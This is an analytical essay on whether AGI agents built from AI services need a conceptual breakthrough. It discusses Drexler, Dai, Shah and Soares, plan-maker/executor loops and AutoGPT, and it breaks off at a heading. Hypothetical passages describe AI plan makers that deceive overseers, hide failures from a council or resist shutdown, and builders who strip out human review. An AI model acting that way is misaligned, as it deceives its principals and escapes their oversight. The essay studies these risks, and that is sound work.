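# Whether building AGI out of AI services takes a harder breakthrough than building the services

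## The argument that AGI needs breakthroughs and services do not

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler (2019) claims that building an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent takes conceptual breakthroughs and that building AI services does not. An AI service is a system that delivers bounded results for a task, such as translating a document, using bounded resources in bounded time. By breakthroughs he means new ideas that extra computing power, data or ordinary engineering cannot replace. The AGI agent is the older picture of general AI: one autonomous system with general ability, which modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. In Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many bounded services can together do any task, including making new services. He makes the claim about breakthroughs three times within four pages, never in more than a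 sentence, and gives most of his reasons in a separate chapter on complexity.

### Drexler's premises

Joined up, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A full set of AI services and an AGI agent have to perform the same functions.
2. Engineers can arrive at those functions as services, a step at a time, by automating AI research with the methods they already have.
3. An AGI agent has to hold all of the functions inside one autonomous system that modifies itself.
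4. Holding them in that way is harder than having them side by side.
5. The extra difficulty is of the kind that only a conceptual breakthrough removes.

Drexler puts the most effort, in section 13, into arguing that an AGI agent must perform the same functions as AI services. To build a better version of itself, an agent must do what an AI laboratory does: decide what a new component is for, design it, test it, put it to use, watch how it performs and upgrade it. People tend to imagine self-improvement as one simple power, and the name hides the research programme it requires. Drexler applies the same argument to general ability. An agent that can drive a car, prove a theorem and care for a patient must contain the equivalent of driving, proving and nursing services, plus something that coordinates them.

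Drexler supports the step-by-step route by pointing to what developers were already doing in 2019. They built components for vision, planning and speech separately, then combined them. A self-driving car that talks with its passengers would contain all three. Developers had also begun to automate parts of their own research. In section 12.9, he concludes that CAIS grows out of such incremental automation, within established methods of development.

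The AGI agent has to combine the same functions in a single system. Under CAIS, Drexler writes in section 12.6, the systems that develop AI are separate from the products they develop, and engineers can see which part does what. In the AGI agent, developer and product are the same opaque system. He calls this a compression of functionality and says the rewards of this compression are "difficult to see". In section 13.5 he adds that the capabilities must exist and somebody must also integrate them into a "single, autonomous, self-modifying agent".

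Drexler gives an argument that AGI is harder to build than the services, but not that it needs a breakthrough. In section 12.1 he says that AGI models "look toward" breakthroughs, which describes what believers in AGI expect. In section 12.6 he says that the AGI model is "widely regarded" as requiring them, which reports an opinion without naming anyone who holds it. He asserts the need in his own voice only in section 12.9, as one item in a list of the advantages of CAIS.

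Drexler is also not quite consistent about what the breakthroughs are for. He ties them to self-improvement and subsequent safe use in section 12.1, but to implementation and safe use in section 12.9. A missing idea about safe use would delay only careful developers, so it gives no general reason to expect AGI agents to arrive late. On self-improvement, he remarks in section 13.2 that writers on AGI usually assume some unexplained breakthrough in machine learning, and that a believer in services could assume the same one. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks AGI agents would overtake services, but a breakthrough that both designs can use doesn't make AGI agents harder to build than services. The argument therefore has to rest on integration.

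### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had published a summary of Drexler's report, why Drexler expected a gap between powerful services and the first AGI agents. The gap matters because Drexler's proposals for defence depend on a period of "unopposed preparation" in between. Dai's best guess was that the lines about breakthroughs gave the reason, but he could find nothing that explained them.

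Dai asked Shah where the supporting arguments were. Shah named six sections, warning that he had found them by skimming the table of contents: 1 (research and development as the way to superintelligence), 8 (strong optimisation), 12.6 (how the two designs are organised differently), 13 (complexity), and 17 and 38 (dividing work among specialists). Dai read them and answered that most show only that AGI agents will not come earlier than CAIS, whereas Drexler needs to show that they will come later.

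Even if AGI cannot come before the services it is built from, it could come soon after them. Similarly, any workshop that can build a motorcycle can build an engine, so motorcycles will not come before engines. But a workshop that already has a good engine, a frame and two wheels may need only an afternoon to build a motorcycle, so there need not be years of engines without motorcycles.

Drexler's best argument about order, in section 11, has this form. If some technology lets people build agents that improve themselves, the same technology lets them build AI development services, and developers would naturally use it to build the services first. This implies that services will not lag behind agents, but leaves open how much later agents will come. Drexler's argument about optimisation has the same limit. Training a component hard on one bounded task strips out whatever does not serve the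 task. This makes an agent less likely to emerge by accident among the services, but it does not stop anyone from building one deliberately. And if specialists do most work more cheaply than a generalist, fewer people will want the generalist, but that does not make it harder to build.

Dai thought that even section 13 mostly argues that AGI is not simpler than CAIS, which is weaker than saying it is more complex. This reading fits what Drexler told Shah in emails that Shah later published with permission. Drexler was arguing against the widespread intuition that agents would by nature be more integrated, flexible or efficient than services, which he attributed to an illusion of simplicity. Showing that the two designs need the same machinery is enough to dispel that illusion, but it doesn't show that AGI needs more.

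Dai found more on this in only one passage, the sentence in section 13.5 about a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent. He set alignment aside, assuming that somebody would be willing to build an unaligned agent if it were easy enough, and asked why integration would add significant complexity.

The extra breakthrough is hard to find in Drexler's own description of AGI as a single, self-modifying, autonomous system. A *single* system needs its parts to work together smoothly, but Drexler says in section 13.3 that fully developed CAIS includes a service that coordinates the other services and gives them a seamless interface. A *self-modifying* system needs the means to develop new abilities, which CAIS has by definition. An *autonomous* system continues without people approving each step, so making CAIS autonomous appears to mean removing that approval from the design.

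A defender could instead answer that a system that rewrites itself while it works has to keep working through every change, whereas a laboratory can test a new component before retiring the old one. That would be a real engineering difference, and Drexler comes close to it in section 12.7, where he praises stable components that engineers can test separately. But he presents this as an advantage in safety and reliability, not as a reason that agents are hard to build. An agent whose developers replaced its parts from outside would also avoid the problem.

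Dai had a further objection, which applies even if agents do need a breakthrough. In 2019 nobody knew how to use the techniques of the time for many things that CAIS would have to do. So CAIS needs breakthroughs too, and it is unclear why the one for agents should come last.

Suppose that a complete set of services needs *n* breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, and that an AGI agent needs those *n* and one more. The agent arrives later than the services only if the extra breakthrough comes last. If we know nothing about the order, the chance of that is 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in two if the services need one breakthrough and one in ten if they need nine. Drexler's second premise amounts to *n* = 0, in which case the agent is certain to come later. For any other *n*, a confident forecast of delay requires some reason to think that the extra breakthrough is harder than the rest.

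Drexler's argument leaves open whether *n* = 0. He shows that AI research often advances by small steps and that people can automate many of them, but he doesn't show that small steps lead to superhuman performance at every task, which is what he means by "comprehensive." Later developments don't settle the question either, because one can argue about whether large language models were a new idea or an old one scaled up.

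### Shah's replies

Shah proposed long-term planning as a different candidate for the missing idea, instead of defending the point about integration. Long-term planning here means choosing present actions for their effects months or years ahead and revising the plan as events unfold. He said that every technique then in use produced systems that optimise over a bounded period. Developers train a system on episodes of some length, and the training rewards nothing that happens after an episode ends. It was unclear to him how this would produce a system that plans for the very long term, though he could think of one concrete and somewhat plausible route, powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment. He suggested that long-term planning was perhaps what Drexler meant by conceptual breakthroughs.

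Perhaps it was, but this is Shah's conjecture. Dai replied that strategic planning might plausibly be one of the last services to arrive, and that Drexler does not seem to make the argument himself. The version of the breakthrough claim that people still argue about is therefore largely Shah's, and whether it is true does not depend on anything in section 13.

When Dai asked why this problem should be harder than the others, Shah said he shared Drexler's intuition that it is hard in some more fundamental way, but did not really know why he had it. One possible reason was that machine learning seemed very good at learning tasks and very bad at learning explicit reasoning. He pictured CAIS as a world in which explicit reasoning never reaches the human level, and developers compensate by using good simulators, pooling data from many copies of a system, and trying many designs and keeping the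 best. Another possible reason was that people tend to build things from parts they understand and can predict, so that they can say something about how the whole will behave. CAIS suits this approach, but an engineer trying to "figure out how to plan for the very long term" has no such part to start from.

The remark about explicit reasoning is the most outdated. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) mentions in a footnote that Qwen3-8B, a small, freely downloadable language model trained to reason, did respectably in coding and mathematics. Competence at mathematics falls short of being able to run a project for two years. But if long-term planning looked fundamentally hard because explicit reasoning was weak, much of the reason for that view is gone.

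Shah's remark about understandable parts has held up only partly, and it never clearly supported Shah's position. Drexler concedes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that training models to learn "everything" at once has proved unexpectedly powerful, and nobody assembled those models from parts with predictable behaviour. Where engineers do work the way Shah described, they connect finished components. Drexler's example is Biomni, a system from a group at Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. But if people are good at joining parts whose behaviour they know, they should also be good at joining services into an agent.

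The point about bounded training is stronger because it does not depend on what machine learning was bad at in 2019. But it assumes that a system trained on short episodes will not plan well over much longer periods. Shah gave no evidence for this, which is understandable in a short exchange of comments.

Shah also had another answer, which narrows the claim to a particular kind of AGI agent. Dai had proposed connecting a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and letting both call on other services over the internet. Shah thought that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent. As Shah understood Drexler, an AGI agent is optimised as a whole until all of its intelligence is directed at one long-term goal, much as end-to-end training shapes a whole system by its final result instead of training the parts separately. The connected services have not been optimised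 in that way, and their goal depends on what somebody asks the planner to do.

This may well be right about Drexler, and it protects the breakthrough claim. But if only a system shaped as a whole counts as an AGI agent, the claim does not cover agents made by connecting services, and it can no longer be used to predict when those agents will arrive or how capable they will be. Dai was asking about those agents. Shah granted that the distinction does not clearly solve any major problem. He thought it mattered mostly for the safety measures people can add, such as reading the plan before anything acts on it.

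He ended up agreeing with Dai that the relative difficulty of AGI is an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments are not strong enough to oblige everyone to accept his position. But he thought Drexler had made arguments, in terms that people in the field were not used to, which seems a fair description. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of Drexler's outlook. A writer who starts from that view will focus on showing that intelligence need not take the form of a creature with goals. Whether someone could build such a creature from the available parts is a side question for him, and the report treats it as one.

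### When the services include building agents

Drexler's own statements pose a further difficulty for the argument. In section 12.10 he says AI services would lower the barriers to developing AGI, and that people will probably build it unless someone actively prevents them. In section 13.3 he says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he counts building unaligned AGI agents among the services. In section 14.4 he repeats that people could use superintelligent-level services to make general, autonomous, self-modifying systems.

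These statements limit how long the forecast delay can be. Let *C* be the date when services become comprehensive, *A* the date when somebody can first have an AGI agent, and *d* the time the services need to design, train and test an agent once a client has asked for one. Since building agents is one of the services, *A* can be no later than *C* + *d*. Now let *S* be a date before *C*, when services already surpass people at very many tasks but not all of them. The time from *S* to *A* may be long, but it cannot be longer than the time from *S* to *C*, plus *d*.

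So unless *d* is large, any substantial delay has to come before services become comprehensive. *d* could be large if an agent needed an enormous training run, or experience of the world that nobody can speed up. But Drexler expects AI services to accelerate AI development greatly, and he never suggests that an agent would be slow to build.

It also follows that "AGI (but not CAIS)" is the wrong way to divide the breakthroughs, at least for finished CAIS. If agents need a new idea, a set of services that can build agents must either already contain that idea or be able to come up with it. If the services already contain it, CAIS needed the breakthrough too; otherwise, a client can order the breakthrough from them.

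Drexler can reply that his abstract calls the services "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that they approach completeness and may never reach it. The date *C* is then pushed back, perhaps indefinitely, and the interesting period is the long approach to it, with superhuman services in most fields and gaps in a few. There could be no AGI agents for years during that period, but this would be because building agents, or some ability it depends on, was among the gaps. The claim then becomes a guess about the order in which services arrive rather than a contrast between two kinds of AI. None of the premises listed above concerns that order, though Shah's conjecture about long-term planning does.

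Some of what Drexler writes makes it doubtful even that AGI would come late in the order of development. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and describes AGI as a possible branch off the path that leads to CAIS. In section 11.7 he notes that systems of stable, optimised components can implement fully general mechanisms. In section 14.8 he warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Agent-like behaviour is less than an AGI agent, so this does not flatly contradict the claim that AGI needs a new idea. But it is odd to hold that claim while worrying that agent-like behaviour may emerge by accident from connected services.

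Services could come first even if AGI needs no breakthrough. A critic quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, rejects Drexler's vision because he expects a single trained agent to eventually do better at most tasks. He still expects services to arrive first, because developers can usually get a structured system running earlier, and with less computing power, than one trained end to end. On that view, the delay lasts only until computing power is cheap enough or someone spends enough. Drexler adds that demand for agents would be weak, because they would offer little extra value once good services were available. He nevertheless expects people to build AGI, because the wish to realise it is widespread.

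### What Drexler has written since

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and noted what language models had changed. He thought its general model of AI development fit reality quite well, but he conceded some points in the sections relevant here.

He wrote of section 12 that the world so far seemed to be one of AI services, but that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than people had thought. He also thought developers would probably build AGI agents even though services had made them less valuable. His new summary of the section leaves out the need for conceptual breakthroughs. He wrote of section 13 that language models suggest how one system can perform a broad range of tasks, which makes implementation easier and undercuts his argument "significantly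 (but not decisively)".

Drexler's concession weakens the complexity argument, which depended on it being hard to get many functions into one system. A language model translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code, and no engineer had to build in a separate service for each. The breadth came from training one network on a great deal of text. So making the system *single* turned out to be easy, and by Drexler's own account, *autonomous* looked closer than before. That leaves *self-modifying*, which may be why he wrote "not decisively", though he did not say. A language model in ordinary use does not rewrite itself, but it's unclear that an agent has to do so to be general and pursue a goal for a long time.

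*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, raises the same problem. It reads the report as describing an economy in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task, though it allows that Drexler may not have meant this. It argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. If services are built this way, the order of events in Drexler's second premise is partly reversed. The premise has services accumulating until together they amount to generality, but with foundation models much of the generality comes first and developers derive the services from it. Drexler remarked in his review that generality facilitates specialisation. That is true, and it supports the claim that services are useful, but not the claim that a general system is the hard part.

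In the same review, he still wrote that powerful unitary agents seem both riskier and more difficult to develop than equally capable arrangements of task-focused agents. This is a much weaker claim than his earlier one, because developers deal with greater difficulty every year by spending money.

The essays Drexler has published since 2024 in his online series *AI Prospects* depart further from his 2019 wording. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models might become, but maintains that the broader picture still holds. He now expects AGI to take the form of an ecosystem in which large models specialise in being general. They hold the context, assign the work and direct smaller specialists. He argues that coordination, which used to need special engineering skill, is becoming a task for AI. His survey of how far industry has adopted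 such systems deserves little weight, because it is a language model's summary that he says he did not check. His argument counts against the old premise about integration, because if AI systems can increasingly do the work of joining AI systems together, that work is unlikely to be the step that needs a breakthrough. He also notes that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own.

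Self-improvement was the other thing that was supposed to need a new idea, and it has turned out not to need one either. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler says that AI-driven acceleration of AI research has already begun a systemic kind of recursive improvement. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an undated retrospective recent enough to mention Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, he says there is no need for a breakthrough to "self" improvement and asks where the self would be. He means this as a point in favour of services, and in 2019 it would have been one. But an agent with access to the same research services could have them build its successor, so it would not need a breakthrough either.

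In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still allows that people may develop unified agents, and he accepts that a system which persistently pursues unbounded goals would favour gaining resources and preserving itself. But he denies that high capability has to come with such goals. He argues that whether it does depends on design choices and the structure of tasks. This is probably a better argument than the one about breakthroughs, but it supports a different conclusion, that developers can do without AGI agents. Someone who wants one anyway will conclude from the same argument that the goals are a matter of design. The design may still be hard, but then some particular ability should be hard to get, and Drexler does not name one in the essay.

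## Joining a plan maker to a plan executor

Shah suggested that two services could share any long-term task. A plan maker runs for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Shah offered this example to show that connected services could be generally intelligent without the dangers of an AGI agent. Dai used the same example in a proposal to connect services into an agent, and took it as a sign that an agent would be easy to build.

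### The loop on a two-year project

The program that joins the two services is short. Shah described only the services, so this version adds a place to store results and a rule for replanning when something unexpected happens.

```
goal   = the client's request
record = empty
plan   = make_plan(goal, record)              (at most one hour)

while the plan has steps left:
    wait until the next step is due
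    result = execute(next step)               (at most one hour)
    cross the step off and add the result to the record
    if the result is not what the plan expected:
        plan = make_plan(goal, record)        (at most one hour)
```

Suppose that a parish council wants its disused football pitch to become a meadow with at least twenty kinds of wildflower in two years' time, for no more than £5,000. The executor can send emails, order goods and book contractors. Grass on an old pitch tends to crowd out wildflowers, so people who make meadows often start with yellow rattle, a plant that feeds on the roots of grasses and weakens them. They have to sow it in autumn, because the seeds need a cold winter before they germinate. Some of the calls might go like this:

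| Month | Call | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (July) | Plan maker | The request and an empty record | Thirty dated steps, including yellow rattle this October, young wildflowers next October and a count in the final July |
| 0 (July) | Executor | "Order a soil test" | The laboratory's report; £80 spent |
| 3 (October) | Executor | "Book a contractor to sow yellow rattle" | Whole pitch sown; £700 spent |
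| 9 (April) | Executor | "Ask the volunteers to count rattle seedlings" | Plenty on the south half, almost none on the north half |
| 9 (April) | Plan maker | The request and the record, including the count | A new plan: sow the north half again in October and put most of the young plants in the south half |
| 15 (October) | Executor | "Buy young plants of 25 kinds and have them planted" | Planting finished; £1,900 spent |
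| 24 (July) | Executor | "Ask the volunteers to count the kinds in flower" | 22 kinds; no steps left |

No call needs any memory of the earlier ones. When the executor buys the plants in month 15, its input need not mention that the rattle failed on the north half, or even that the council has a deadline. Only the goal, the plan and the record last from one call to the next, and all three are stored as text.

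If the plan maker runs five times for an hour each, and the executor sixty times for ten minutes each, the whole project uses fifteen hours of running time, less than 0.1 per cent of two years. But the run length of the whole system, meaning how long it keeps operating, is two years. Its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the outcomes that make a plan good or bad are, is also two years at the start.

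The long run length comes from the storage and the loop, which any programmer can write. The planning horizon comes from the plan maker, which has to decide in its first hour that somebody should sow rattle in October to get flowers twenty-one months later. The storage only preserves that decision. With a bad plan maker, the same loop would still run for two years, but the council's field would have grass and no flowers.

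The rule for planning again also matters because it spares the plan maker from preparing for every outcome in advance. If each of thirty steps can turn out in two ways, a plan that covers every combination has 2³⁰ branches, about a billion. A plan maker that runs again after each surprise has to deal only with the surprises that happen, at most thirty. Shah's original pair, where the executor works through a plan made once, would therefore suit only projects in which little goes wrong. Planning again takes little compute, but each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

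### One level up

Shah first thought the combination would have no convergent instrumental subgoals. These are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any long-term goal, and much of the worry about AGI agents concerns them. He couldn't see where long-term optimisation would come from if every part of the system was bounded.

Wei Dai answered that it would come from the plan maker. He saw no reason why limiting the plan maker's running time would stop it from answering a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that causes human extinction and includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who had removed whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and optimised the plan maker to write for machines instead.

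The meadow project has a milder version of the same problem. The council might lose interest after a year and sell the pitch, so a plan maker that rates plans only by the number of flowers in the final July could include a step to obtain a long lease on the land or to leave the failed seedlings out of the reports to the council. It could think of either step well within an hour, so the one-hour limit doesn't protect against them.

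Shah agreed that he had said the wrong thing. He now placed the subgoals "one level up", in the plan that the service produces rather than in the service itself. This felt to him like a different and easier problem, though he said he couldn't really explain why. He suggested two possible reasons. The subgoals appear only if somebody tells the plan maker to maximise an outcome, and it should be easier to ask it to do something "interpreted pragmatically and not literally". Anything one level up is also easier to point at and interpret, so people should be able to notice and fix bad subgoals more easily.

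Both reasons have some force. In the loop above, the plan is stored as text in a file between calls, so the council's clerk could open it and find the step about the lease. A single trained network that pursues a goal of its own has no equivalent file. The request is also text, and the clerk could add that the council must remain free to change its mind. A plan maker that understands ordinary English would then have a reason to leave the lease out.

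But a readable plan may still be uninformative. "Agree terms with the landowner" might be an innocent step or the first part of a trick, depending on how the executor carries it out and on reasons that the plan maker need not write down. Somebody also has to reread the plan whenever it changes, which could be every week. Rejecting every plan that contains instrumental subgoals would be a mistake, because any sensible two-year plan sets money aside and guards against interruption. The reader has to judge when guarding against interruption has turned into resisting the client, which is harder than looking for forbidden words.

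Shah expected the objection that people might not use safeguards even if they are easy. He replied that easy safeguards could become best practice, and that a builder wouldn't gain much by removing them. That is plausible for a parish council, but less so for Dai's hurried builder, who would save the time people would have spent reading. Dai said he only vaguely understood Shah's point.

Drexler later proposed the open agency model, which makes the inspection part of the design. Generative models produce a variety of proposals, other models criticise them to help with the choice, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions. His everyday example is travel planning, where the bounded task at the end is making the reservations. In the meadow loop, the plan maker would produce several plans instead of one, and a set of critics would review them before one reached the executor. A bad plan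 would be less likely to get through, provided the critics don't share the plan maker's mistakes. But the arrangement still needs models that can propose good plans, and a builder who doesn't want the critics can delete the call to them.

Neither Shah nor Dai spelled out what Shah's correction implies about the difficulty of building agents. Shah had said that with the usual AGI agent, the long-term optimisation seems to have to happen at the base level, inside the trained system, and that nobody knew how to do this. If it can happen one level up, a composed agent, meaning a long-running system made by connecting services, can do without that unknown method as long as it has a plan maker that writes good long-term plans. The plan maker may be very hard to build, but it is a service, and once it exists, making an agent from it takes little extra work.

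### Whether a plan maker is a service

Much depends on whether a long-term plan maker counts as a service. Shah defined a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. He said that a plan maker qualifies, and that he meant all his claims about services to cover plan makers too.

This seems to conflict with his own summary of Drexler. According to the summary, a service's task is bounded, so it won't run a long-term planning process and won't have the usual dangerous subgoals. But a plan maker does run a long-term planning process, and finishes it within the hour. It is a counterexample to the summary's apparent assumption that a system with a short run length must also have a short planning horizon.

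Peter McCluskey, another commenter on the summary, thought Dai had assumed too much. He read section 27 as implying that Drexler would consider a general long-term planner too dangerous. He thought "cure cancer" was too broad a goal for Drexler to consider safe, and he took sections 27 and 28 to mean that people should break such goals into narrower tasks. After rereading, he revised his account somewhat, saying that senior human decision makers would have a service with some ability to plan strategy. It would be powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and they would probably restrict access to it. He suspected Drexler was being deliberately vague about what safeguards the service itself would contain.

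The report supports both readings. Drexler says in the title of section 26 that superintelligent systems can safely provide "design and planning services", and in section 30.5 he lists strategic planning, along with translation and theorem proving, among the tasks one might use to check that a learning system is general. So he counts planning as something services do. But his main example in section 26 is engineering design, and he says most planning of this kind serves ends that are themselves "bounded in space, time, and value".

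In section 27 he describes AI systems that suggest strategic options while people choose among them. He thinks there is usually time for this, because a strategy can take years to work out and still provide for instant action, as American nuclear strategy does. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since handing over increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. That section predicts who will make the decisions, but it does not say that anyone will restrict access to the planning service, which is McCluskey's inference.

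Requiring goals to be bounded also doesn't rule out long-term planning. The council's request concerns one field, one date and one budget, so it is bounded in all three of the ways Drexler describes, but meeting it still requires planning two years ahead. A stricter rule that rejected "cure cancer" would still allow the meadow request.

Breaking a broad goal into narrow tasks doesn't remove the need for a planner. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as a single task for a single system, which seems right. But in section 28 he counts managing projects and allocating resources among the roles in biomedical research, and he expects AI to be able to automate the full range of managerial tasks as well as the technical ones. Someone or something still has to decide which experiments to fund this year for the sake of a treatment ten years from now. The whole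 system is not an autonomous agent if people make that decision, but if a service makes it, that service is a long-term planner.

If Shah is right that plan makers are services, then any difficulty in long-term planning is a difficulty in building the services, and combining them into an agent takes about ten more lines of code. His conjecture about a missing idea would then mean that one particular service will arrive late, which Dai had already called plausible.

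If McCluskey is right, powerful planners exist but most people can't use them. Those with access can build an agent as easily as before. Everyone else has to wait until somebody leaks, copies or independently develops a planner, and how long that takes depends on security and law, not on a conceptual breakthrough. McCluskey noted that this scenario requires fairly responsible organisations to develop comprehensive services well before anyone else has AI of equal power. He thought this plausible but among the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

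It also requires the services on public sale to be too narrow for random people to assemble into an agent. McCluskey's example was a robot car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. The combination did not sound dangerous to him, though he had looked for risks for only a few minutes and wanted a better argument. That was a natural list in 2019, but the services on sale now include general language models that will write a plan for almost anything. The public therefore has a plan maker, though its plans may be poor.

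The delay comes from a missing idea only if nobody can make a good long-term planner, and in that case the services themselves are still incomplete.

### Soares on wanting and long tasks

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that the AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and that these two observations were more or less the same fact.

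Soares reasons that the world is large and keeps upsetting plans, so a system that drifted to a new target whenever it met an obstacle would rarely reach a distant target. A system that does reach distant targets therefore probably keeps coming back to the same target, whatever gets in its way. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes only what the system does, not what it feels. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

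He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good food and the admiration of friends, and once they were clever enough they invented birth control. Together, the two claims lead to the usual worry that a system very good at getting round obstacles, with a target nobody chose, may treat a person who could shut it down as another obstacle.

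By Soares's definition, the meadow loop wants a meadow, because when the rattle failed on the north half, the system made a new plan for the same twenty kinds of flower. But that want is set by the stored request, a line of text that the clerk can edit. If the clerk replaces it with a request for a car park, the system will pursue a car park just as steadily, using the same plan maker and executor.

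Some commenters on the post replied, roughly, that if an AI system wants something only in the sense that it proposes good ways round obstacles when asked for that thing, people can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test for. In these critics' view, Soares establishes wanting in the weak sense and then draws conclusions that require the strong one. Others defended him, saying that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that how well people can see and control what it wants is a separate question.

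The critics seem right about the loop. It persists because it stores a goal and makes repeated calls, and neither of these makes the goal hard to change. Soares's claim about unintended targets could still be right, because a plan maker trained to solve very hard problems might have acquired a target of its own and could then write plans that serve that target as well as the request. The clerk's power to edit the request would not help against such a target. Whether the plan maker acquires one depends on how developers train it.

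A later review of the post accepts the link between long tasks and wanting, but calls it obvious and says it doesn't show that disaster follows. An AI system might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and might choose integrity when the two conflict. Developers might build its drive to finish so that turning against its users never appeals to it. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer's best observation is that the same fact pleases or worries people depending on what they hope for. An investor may complain that AI can't yet found and run a company, while somebody else finds that limitation reassuring, and developers are working to remove it.

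A little evidence supports the part of Soares's argument about obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tests the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. The researchers built simple artificial tests of these qualities and compared AI agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others had correlations above 0.8. We would expect this if recovering from surprises were a large part of the work. But the researchers call their results preliminary, and better models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a high correlation would be likely even if adaptability were not the cause. SWE-bench also tests fixing faults in programs,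 which is very different from running a project for two years.

Soares was writing about danger, but if he is right, his argument also counts against the need for a separate breakthrough to build agents. A set of services that could complete long tasks would already behave as if it had goals, so nobody would have to add them separately.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Programmers tried the loop in public in the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, was a short script that called a language model in three roles. One call carried out the task at the top of a list, another read the result and proposed new tasks, and a third put the list in order. A database stored the results so later calls could look them up. The first version had no tools, so it could only write text about each task.

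AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, could do more. It let GPT-4 search the web, use files and run code. The user gave the program a short list of goals, and before each action it had the model write down its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own performance. By default it then waited for the user's approval, but the user could turn this off and let it run on its own, much as Dai had imagined.

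Both programs quickly became famous but finished little. AutoGPT often repeated searches, or lost track of what it had done and started over, while the user paid for every call. BabyAGI tended to add tasks faster than it completed them, and its script didn't check whether it had reached the objective.

The storage and the loop worked in both programs, in that they kept running, though this was part of the problem. The individual calls lacked good judgement about what to do next and whether the last step had worked. GPT-4 could write a sensible-looking plan for a two-year project in under a minute, but it was much worse at noticing that the plan had gone wrong and changing it, which a loop can't make up for.

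The loop has changed little since. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex still call a model, run the command it returns, add the output to the record and call the model again, often with a written plan that the model revises as it goes. With a 2026 model, the loop can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours, including jobs where the first approach fails. Since the connecting software is much the same in outline, most of the improvement must have come from the models.

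That is roughly what Dai's side of the argument would predict, but it doesn't settle whether long-term planning needed a new idea. Besides putting better general models into the old loop, developers trained the models on tasks that require many actions in a row, including using tools and recovering from errors. So some of what looks like a better component comes from training the model to work as part of an agent.

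## How errors add up over long tasks

Any model that makes occasional mistakes will have trouble finishing a task with hundreds of steps. AutoGPT may have failed at long tasks for this reason, or because GPT-4 lacked some idea about planning. If accumulated mistakes are the only problem, developers don't need a breakthrough and only have to make each step more reliable, which they do every year.

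### Small errors multiplied

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to one half and solving for *n* shows that the system has an even chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance |
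|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

If a system's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a test of single steps will show an improvement of less than one point, but the system can now handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. The arithmetic also makes failure at long tasks weaker evidence that a new idea is needed. The same improvement can take a system from almost never finishing a thousand-step task to finishing more than a third of them, even if nobody has discovered how to make it plan. Someone who saw only the results on long tasks might well think there had been a breakthrough.

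In practice, mistakes can often be repaired. When the yellow rattle failed on the north half of the council's field, the plan maker had it sown again. If a system notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps do lasting damage. With an error rate of 1 per cent and nine mistakes in ten repaired, a hundred-step project succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 37. Learning to repair mistakes can therefore help as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth.

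The assumption that all steps are equally hard matters more here. Suppose a project has 100 steps. The system succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time on 99 of them, but only 20 per cent of the time on the other, perhaps deciding what to do about the north half. The whole project then succeeds about 18 per cent of the time, mainly because the system lacks one particular ability. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would only raise the success rate to 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the average success rate per step, which is still 99.1 per cent, could easily blame an accumulation of small errors instead.

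### Ord's half-life

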